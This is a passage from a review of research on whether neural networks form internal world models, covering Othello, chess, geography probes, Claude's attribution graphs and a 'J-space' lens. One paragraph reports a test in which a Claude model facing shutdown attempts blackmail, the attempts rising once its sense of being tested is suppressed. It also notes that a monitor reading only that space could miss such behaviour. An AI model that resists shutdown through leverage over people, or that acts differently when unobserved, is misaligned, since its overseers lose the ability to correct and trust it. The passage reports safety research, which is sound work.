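The episode also shows that a failed probe proves little. Li's group reasonably concluded that the board had no simple linear form, but they had only tested for it in terms the network didn't use. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and give gravity as an example. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity for the network to represent, even though it looks like a nonlinear code to someone looking for distance.

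### Many small rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. A person would update the board by flipping the captured discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a full game, because applying 60 moves one after another would take about 60 layers and it has only eight. It has to compute the current board from the whole move list instead.

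The easy part of tracking the board is telling which squares are occupied. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the model only has to check whether it appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy using the model's activations after the first layer's attention step. They also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier positions) that drew only on one player's moves, which fits the "mine" and "yours" coding.

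Working out who owns each disc is harder. In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme that Nanda had set up reported in a blog post that the model does this with a large collection of local rules. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* quotes the rule that one unit follows: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is a sensible guess because a disc at A4 often captures the discs beside it in the same row. When the new disc captures only along a column or diagonal, the guess is wrong, and other units usually correct it in later layers. The rule applies only to those squares, so the model needs separate rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

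The students could not rule out that the model also contains a compact algorithm, and Mitchell noted that their report had not been peer reviewed. But their account fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that, in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most of the board is full and any empty square is likely to be playable, so a shortcut might be enough to find legal moves. Yet editing the model's internal board still changed its late-game predictions (0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit). The model therefore seems to have more than one way to find a legal move.

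The local rules describe how Othello-GPT computes the board, which is consistent with the earlier claim that it represents the board and uses it. A bag of heuristics can therefore produce a world model. Mitchell has a more demanding standard, a model that is compact and adaptable. She compares Othello-GPT's version to Ptolemy's epicycles and points out that it can't easily be adapted to a 10×10 board. Transfer experiments can test whether such structure helps with new tasks.

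Some of a model's internal board representation can serve more than one set of rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained single models on several variants of Othello. Board vectors from a probe for one variant could edit the model's internal board state in another variant almost as well as that variant's own vectors, even when the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar.

### Chess from human games

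Nanda's edits worked on the model trained on random games but worked poorly on the one trained on human games. This left open whether networks form usable board representations only from vast amounts of artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello collection was too small. He trained two models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the Othello collection. The models read the games one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish.

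Karvonen's linear probes classified each square of the chessboard as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 classes. They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights. The second figure is high partly because so many squares are empty.

To intervene, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the written game unchanged. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the model still tried to move it. After the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal on that board.

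The edit did more than discourage moves from that square. After the edit, 85.4% of the moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal only on the board without the piece. An example would be a queen moving to the square where the deleted pawn had stood. As a side effect, the edit made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

Karvonen also found evidence that the model represents the players' skill. A linear probe could tell games by weak players (rated below 1550 on the Elo scale of playing strength) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. He then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it played. This raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started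 from boards set up by 20 random moves. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector hardly raised the win rate, but subtracting it lowered the rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

Karvonen suggests that after a random opening, the model predicts the moves of weak players. Under the theory of ideal prediction, we would expect this for text by many writers. The model has learned a representation of the board together with a human-shaped prior, and how well it plays depends on both.

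### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

All these tests used positions from ordinary or random games, or edits of them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for positions where chess models break the rules. They tested for soundness, meaning that a model never produces a continuation that the true rules forbid. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves s, and let m(s) be the model's move. The model is sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal sequence s after which some legal move exists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that this goal is achievable in principle.

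Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Three collections contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained skilled or human play, including Karvonen's Lichess games. One objective was ordinary next-token prediction, and another trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations. The other two were these same objectives with a linear board probe trained together with the model.

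In each test game the model played Black from a ten-move opening taken from its training data. White was an adversary that made only legal moves. For every legal move a, the adversary looked up the model's probabilities for all the illegal replies and noted the highest. It then played the move for which this number was largest:

a* = argmax over a in W(s) of [ max over b not in W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

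Here M(b | sa) is the probability the model assigns to reply b after the sequence s followed by a. For comparison, the researchers also let White play random legal moves, or the legal moves the model assigned the highest probability. The results below are for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. A game counts as a failure if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

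| White's moves | Games in which the model failed | Share of all games with an illegal move | Share of all games with a false ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own favourites | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Random legal moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Chosen by the adversary | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

On unseen random games, 99.86% of this model's moves were legal. If mistakes occurred independently at that rate, only about 7% of games with 50 replies would contain at least one. The adversary's success shows that the mistakes are concentrated in certain positions, and that an opponent can steer the model into them. Just over half of the adversary's successes were false endings. The model can't have copied these from resigned games, because none of the random games ended in resignation.

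The 67% figure is harder to interpret. The two kinds of failure account for only 25.7 of its 67.3 points, and the paper does not explain the rest. Some of it may come from long games. The training data contained no games longer than 150 moves, and many of the models suddenly became unreliable beyond that length.

None of the 24 models was sound. The two next-token models trained on Lichess games seemed the most robust. The adversary succeeded in about 35% of games against the one trained together with a board probe, and in just under 40% against the one trained without it. But when games started from 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, these figures rose to 79.7% and 86.4%. A model trained on good play tends to steer games back towards positions like those in its data, which hides gaps in what it has learned of the rules. Another 24 models with a different transformer design,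 LLaMA, had the same weaknesses.

### Does the decoded board affect the move?

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded, for several reasons, that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in the prediction. A second adversary chose moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. It succeeded in confusing the probe, but it caused the model in the table to fail in only 54.1% of games, fewer than random moves did. When this adversary got that model to predict an illegal move, the move would have been legal on the decoded board only 14.4% of the time. (The paper's text describes this figure the other way round, but the argument works only if the caption is right.) So the decoded board was usually accurate enough to rule out the illegal move, and the model predicted it anyway.

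The researchers then compared two gradients at the last layer, the direction for changing the activations to improve the decoded board and the direction for improving the next-token prediction. The two were almost at right angles in every model. Training the probe together with the model made little difference. In the next-token model trained this way on 10 million random games, the probe read essentially every square correctly, yet the adversary succeeded 97.6% of the time.

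This seems to contradict Karvonen, whose edits to the model's internal board changed its moves, but the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the network may have finished using the board. Karvonen's board probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and he also edited the activations directly, which Balogh and Jelasity did not do. Their results are therefore strong evidence against using a last-layer probe to identify what determines the move, but weaker evidence that earlier layers ignore the board.

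### Decodable, used and sound

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a simple example of language models trained with reinforcement learning that did not use information probes could decode from them. At every layer, probes perfectly separated legal boards from boards that no game could reach, but the models still proposed moves for the impossible boards. This is only an illustration, because nobody had trained the models to flag such boards, and the probes could partly rely on surface counts.

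A model can also use a state and still be unsound. Karvonen's edits show that his model's moves depended on its board, but only 92% of its moves were legal after an edit. Even a model with a perfect board could make illegal moves if it applied the rules badly. Balogh and Jelasity sorted illegal moves by type. Only two types, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. Trying to move a piece that can't move was much more common, and it could come from a wrong board or a poor grasp of the rules. The models trained on random games had particular trouble with king moves.

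Soundness wouldn't prove that a model represents the whole board. To be sound, a player needs only one legal move in each position, so it could ignore any piece that doesn't affect whether that move is legal. One counterexample would refute soundness, but no number of successful games can prove it, because it is a claim about every legal sequence.

Within these limits, probes can show that information is present, and a linear probe gives a direction that researchers can edit. The case for a board in Othello-GPT is strong because it is supported by comparisons with a random network and with a baseline that excludes captures, as well as by linear decoding and successful edits. High probe accuracy alone would have been much weaker evidence. In the next-token chess model from the table, the probe was right on 95.5% of squares, but on only 88.1% when the count left out squares correctly marked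 empty.

### From one game to general language

Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce an internal state that nobody labelled and that affects the output. It doesn't show that a large language model has formed such a state for geography or medicine. Othello-GPT used all its capacity and 20 million games to learn a single set of rules. Its data contained no errors, and the rules fully determined how each token changed the board. Ordinary text covers many subjects, leaves most facts unstated and includes errors.

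Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello games. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and consider this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier studies provided. This similarity makes the result less dependent on one network. But because the models were trained on Othello games, the study doesn't show what they had learned from ordinary text.

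The failures won't necessarily appear in larger models either. A larger model might learn chess more thoroughly than one with 86 million weights, but it would also have room for more local rules. Mitchell suspects that people form compact models partly because their memory and processing speed are so limited.

Chess can still test large language models through their outputs alone. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes a task in which a model must produce a legal continuation after receiving more than 40 moves and no picture of the board. Such tasks still separate stronger models from weaker ones, while simple questions about a visible board have become too easy to do so.

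## World structure inside large language models

Software can compute the true state of a board game, but not the state of the world that ordinary text describes. Researchers have therefore started with facts that are already recorded exactly, such as the locations of places and the dates of events.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion weights. The names covered places, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines. Linear probes then predicted a latitude and longitude or a date from the activations at the last token of each name. On names not used to fit them, the probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures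 died and 0.75 for the dates of headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Adding a question about the place's location to the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a location whenever it reads a place's name.

A place's location can be predicted from the spelling of its name, without any knowledge of geography. For example, few towns with names ending in "-ville" are in Japan. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore applies its idea of a floor to these probes, using predictors whose only input is which short sequences of characters each name contains.

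| Places | R² from spelling alone | R² from the 7-billion-weight model | R² from the 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For the world and the United States, the probes recover 63% to 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained, so the evidence for a world map holds up. In New York, where names often include a borough or a number, neither model's probe clearly predicts location better than spelling does, so the evidence for a city map does not hold up.

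The same check supports some other well-known claims about language models and weakens others. Probes that predicted a user's age or education from a chatbot's activations were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. Probes for whether a statement is true, fitted on statements about which number is larger or smaller, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier based on wording did no better than chance.

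Gurnee and Tegmark raised another objection to their own result. The model might store only which country each place belongs to, with a separate direction in the activations for each country. A linear probe could then weight each direction by the country's latitude and add them up, which would put every town at the centre of its country using a map that exists only in the probe.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They scored each prediction by the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect map 0. For the largest model, the average score was 0.071 when the probe was fitted with other places from the country and 0.164 when it was not. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but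 not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might instead store which larger or overlapping regions each place belongs to.

A model could store an accurate map as a mere table of facts, like an encyclopedia that lists a city's latitude next to its population, without being able to work anything out from it. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that coordinates are only an ingredient of a working world model. The coordinates would be more interesting if the model used the same stored position to answer questions about climate, neighbouring countries and travel times.

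### Changing the coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that tracked place or time, and tested a few by changing their values. When the smaller Llama-2 model was given text saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", changing the value of one time neuron changed the decade the model predicted for all three works. Setting one place neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. The loss on that word rose by 1.97, which cuts its probability to about a seventh if the loss uses natural logarithms. The researchers chose the contexts where the loss rose most, so this result shows that the neuron matters in some contexts, but not how often.

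In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues altered the internal maps of two older language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They moved a city's activations closer to or further from the ones their probe associated with its true coordinates, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Moving the activations further away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, but moving them closer hardly helped. The researchers suspected the models were already doing about as well as they could.

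Worse answers after such a change suggest that the models use some information along those directions. But many changes can make answers worse, and this one could do so even in a model that stored only which country each city is in. The evidence would be more convincing if moving Tokyo's representation to Lima's coordinates made the model answer "Peru".

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues studied arrangements that exist only in the prompt, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. They looked for directions in a Llama 3.2 model's activations that add like directions in space, so that "above" plus "right" gives "diagonally above and right". After they projected the activations onto a few main axes of variation, the sums came within about 6 degrees of the vectors for the combined relations, compared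 with an average of about 67 degrees in the original activations. This additive structure therefore describes a small part of how the model represents these sentences.

Tehenan and colleagues also report that adding a relation's vector to the activations steers the model towards that relation. But they counted a success when the right word appeared in the output, so a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would also pass, even if it didn't change the position of anything in an internal scene.

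In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe of a model trained only on streets located Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. However, the paper did not show that the model uses those coordinates. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* describes the spatial information in general language models as "weakly integrated into decision-making".

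### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing starts from one answer and works back through the steps that produced it, whereas probing starts from a quantity the researcher has chosen. Single neurons are poor units for this tracing because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead builds a "replacement model". Each layer of a transformer contains a multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. The replacement model substitutes a cross-layer transcoder for these blocks. The transcoder is trained to reproduce their output from a large stock of features while using only a few at a time.

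Many of these features are easy to label. For example, one may be active almost only on text about Texas. For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they check it by changing the matching activations in the original model.

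*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore represented the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the kind that simple word association would produce, so both reasoning in steps and a shortcut contributed to the answer.

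Researchers tested whether Claude plans ahead by having it complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Next-token training therefore didn't prevent the model from selecting a rhyme in advance and writing a line that led to it.

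### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 using separate paths, instead of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens as schoolchildren do. One path combined rough sizes, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum in the low nineties. A second path dealt only with the last digits, using features that act like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

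Neither path is enough by itself, but together they can give an exact answer. If the rough path narrows the sum to the range from 88 to 97 and the other path finds that the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people, while its method of adding came from training on the answers.

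In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by studying individual neurons in several open models. They found that a fairly small set of neurons mattered for arithmetic, and that most of these followed simple rules. One neuron might be active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when an operand is even, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. A late-layer neuron in one of the models raised the scores of answers such as "5", "05" and "005". The researchers concluded that a bag of such heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy.

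The two accounts agree more than their language suggests. Both find overlapping partial rules rather than the schoolbook procedure, and a "sum near 92" feature is much like a neuron for a range of results. But Lindsey and colleagues report more organisation, with two paths that do distinct jobs and meet at the end, while Nikankin and colleagues describe many rules whose contributions are added together. Part of this difference comes from the methods, because a researcher who draws an attribution graph groups related features by hand, which makes the result look more orderly.

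Some of the rules also apply more widely than the word "heuristic" implies. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-plus-9 features active in text with no written sum, for example when Claude had to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic it could use in different settings, though not a general procedure for numbers of any length.

### Words the model is ready to say

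Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses a quicker method on later Claude models. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The researchers compute how each number in the last layer's activation, at t and every later position t′, responds to small changes in h(ℓ, t). They average these responses over positions and 1,000 prompts:

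J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t

The model uses a fixed matrix W to turn its final activation into a score for each token. Applying W to J_ℓ h gives a score for each token at layer ℓ, and the highest-scoring words show what the activation h tends, on average, to make the model say. Averaging is needed because a change in h might make a word more likely on a single prompt for a reason specific to that prompt. The average picks out activity that the model could put into words in many contexts.

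Each row of WJ_ℓ is a direction for one token. At any moment, only a few of these directions are strongly active. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The intervention exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If V contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", and c contains the activation's coordinates along them, the edited activation is h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ exchanges the two coordinates. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the answer matching the new concept ranked first after such exchanges in 70% of cases for Sonnet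 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain a trace of "8", in which case swapping the animals would also swap the answers. The researchers checked this by swapping the answers' own directions at various depths. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first and then the number of legs.

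A language model with a world model should use the same internal state to answer different questions. In one experiment, researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to fit China. Across similar swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, covering 16 kinds of question, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of them may not align with the directions for number words.

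The lens also showed longer calculations proceeding in order. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared first, then 42 at a later layer and 49 near the end. So a model can take steps in a sensible order even if it carries out each one with a collection of rough rules.

### What runs outside the shared space

The J-space is a small part of the activations. The researchers took the average activation pattern for an unspoken intermediate, such as "China" in a question about the country where some landmark stands, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance. Swapping it still changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers also kept the outside part from altering the J-space at later layers, the success rate for swapping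 the outside part fell to 6%.

Other computation in the model doesn't use this space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and several tasks, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read each task.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
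| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a sentence in another language has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently represents the fact that the text is Spanish in more than one form, and changing only the form it can report would not have changed the language it writes in. The separation between what the model can report and what it uses to write was even clearer for line length. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in the right place, but no character count appeared in the J-space. The count appeared there when the researchers asked for it, and changing it altered the reported number without moving the line breaks.

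They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely fell on judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, it fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the written steps could store information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

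The researchers describe the J-space as a channel that many parts of the network write to and read from, so it isn't a module with a single job. They present no evidence that the processing outside it falls into self-contained modules. They borrowed the name "global workspace" from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two of that theory's developers, discuss the comparison in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The Anthropic paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

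Reading the J-space can help people check a model's behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words related to tests and fiction, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does, and a monitor that reads only this space would miss it.

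The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and it shows little in roughly the first third of the layers, where a representation might exist in another format. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### How much of a model these methods explain

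No single percentage captures how much of a model's computation has been explained, because each method measures something different. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original about half the time. For an individual prompt, the researchers add correction terms to make up the difference, but no feature explains those terms. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions.

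The J-space accounts for at most 10% of total activation variance at any layer. The results on two-step questions show that variance is a poor guide to importance, but the low figure is consistent with the results on ordinary text, where removing the strongest J-space directions disrupts next-token prediction at most positions far less than it disrupts answers to those questions. Much of a language model's work is grammar, spelling, formatting and familiar phrases, and these tools are most useful in the rarer cases where it has to combine facts.

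We can say with some confidence that a Claude model represented Texas before it named Austin. Showing that such a model lacks a particular piece of knowledge would require a complete list of what it represents, which nobody can yet produce.

### Do different models converge?

If models learn the structure of the world, different models should come to resemble one another, since they are all learning the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared networks trained on text with networks trained on images and found that the two groups' representations became more alike as the models grew. The comparison was based on how each network arranges the same items, so two networks can be alike even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. For instance, a language model and a vision model are similar in this way if both place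 a cat closer to a dog than to a lorry.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. Suppose two networks represent n items with vectors of d numbers each, and the two sets of vectors are random and unrelated. The squared covariances between the two sets still sum to d²/(n − 1) on average, not zero. For 1,001 items, centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall similarity, gives a score of about 0.09 when d is 100 and about 0.50 when d is 1,000, so wider models look more alike even when their representations are unrelated.

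Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling one model's items and recalculating the score. A shuffle might pair one model's vector for "cat" with the other's vector for "lorry". They count a score as similarity only if it is well above the shuffled scores. When the reported figure is the best match over all layers, they take the best match in each shuffle too. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall similarity disappeared.

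Text and image models still agreed more than chance would predict about which items are close together, though not about how close. The measure of this agreement takes the k nearest items to each item in both networks and counts how many appear on both lists. With n items, unrelated networks of any width would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of these neighbours, or 1% for the ten nearest of 1,001 items. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

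*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the surviving and vanishing measures differ both in whether they look at neighbourhoods or the whole collection, and in whether they compare only relations between items or distances. The paper's subtitle, "Structure over Geometry", summarises what it finds when it tests these differences separately.

Shared neighbourhoods are still a real finding, because captions don't specify how a vision model will arrange the pictures. But they don't show that the common structure comes from the world alone. People chose what to photograph and write about, and models that had learned a human way of sorting things would also have similar neighbourhoods. Shared neighbourhoods also leave out most of what a working world model needs. They can show that two cities belong together, but not how far apart the cities are or which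 road connects them.

### The same picture from a different network

Convergence studies compare how networks arrange many inputs, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same output and found that their internal structure differed greatly. Each network produces one image by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others to produce the same images by ordinary gradient descent.

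The two kinds of network drew nearly identical skulls. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or alter an eye while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the skull's parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation "fractured", because it builds separate copies of structure it should build once, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect each other.

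The comparison shows that a network can produce a perfect output whether its internal organisation is orderly or disordered. It doesn't show that language models are disordered inside. These networks are tiny, and each produces only one image. Evolution with human selection also differs from gradient descent in many ways, including the long series of other images that came before the skull. The orderly effects of exchanging France and China are evidence against the claim that language models are disordered throughout. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect to some degree, and that it would show up when a model has to generalise, be creative or keep learning.

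## Whether learned structure carries over to new tasks

Researchers can look for disorder inside a network without examining its internals, by giving it a task slightly different from the one it learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with taxi routes in Manhattan.

### Good directions without a coherent map

The study represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start and a destination, then listed the compass directions of a route between them. One transformer trained on shortest routes, another on random walks, and a third on routes that were shortest after random changes to the distances to mimic varying traffic. On new pairs of places, all three gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on true shortest routes found the shortest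 one in 97% of cases.

The models also passed the usual checks. Nearly all their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. But legal predictions can be very weak evidence of a world model, as the researchers show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

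A stricter check compares longer continuations, since some states, like 01 and 10 in Zero-One-Random, differ only in later steps. The researchers counted the model as accepting a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%. Their compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test takes routes that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences shown by the model that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces.

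| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% or more |

To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's move with a random legal one and let the model continue. All streets stayed open, and the destination was always reachable. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour at each step.

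The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding false ones only when a route required them. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the model's map.

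The random-walk model handled detours almost perfectly, even though it failed half of the compression test and implied an impossible city, which complicates the link between having a map and handling detours. Unlike the other two models, it kept different states apart and had trained on routes full of wrong turns. The others had trained only on drivers heading efficiently for their destination, so a detour gave them a history unlike anything in their data. A map would have let them cope with that, so their failure is good evidence that they lacked one. The random-walk model's success is weaker evidence that it had a map, because its training data already included wrong turns.

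Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the two Othello models that Li's group trained. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed to match most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and it stopped making legal moves reliably as soon as detours began.

General language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after each. These results are for models available in 2024, and later ones may do better.

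### Two scores for how a model generalises

Rerouting is a single new task, and a model might fail it for reasons mostly unrelated to its map. In their 2025 paper on Kepler and Newton, Vafa and colleagues proposed an "inductive bias probe", which uses many small tasks instead. Although it is called a probe, it doesn't use the model's activations.

The researchers choose a state space and give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled inputs and record its answers to inputs it has not seen. Then they start again with fresh labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all. They don't mark the answers right or wrong, since nothing in the examples determines the label of a state that never appeared. They check the pattern. Inputs in the same state should get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different ones. If m_D(x) is the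 answer to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The probabilities are over datasets and pairs of inputs. The letters stand for the inductive bias towards respecting state and towards distinguishing state.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with positions 1, 2 and 3. The tokens R, L and S mean a step right, a step left and staying put. "R" and "RRL" both end at 2, so a learner that tracks position and has seen "R" labeled 1 should also give "RRL" the label 1. This learner has an R-IB of 1. Its D-IB is only 1/2, because two different positions get the same random label half the time.

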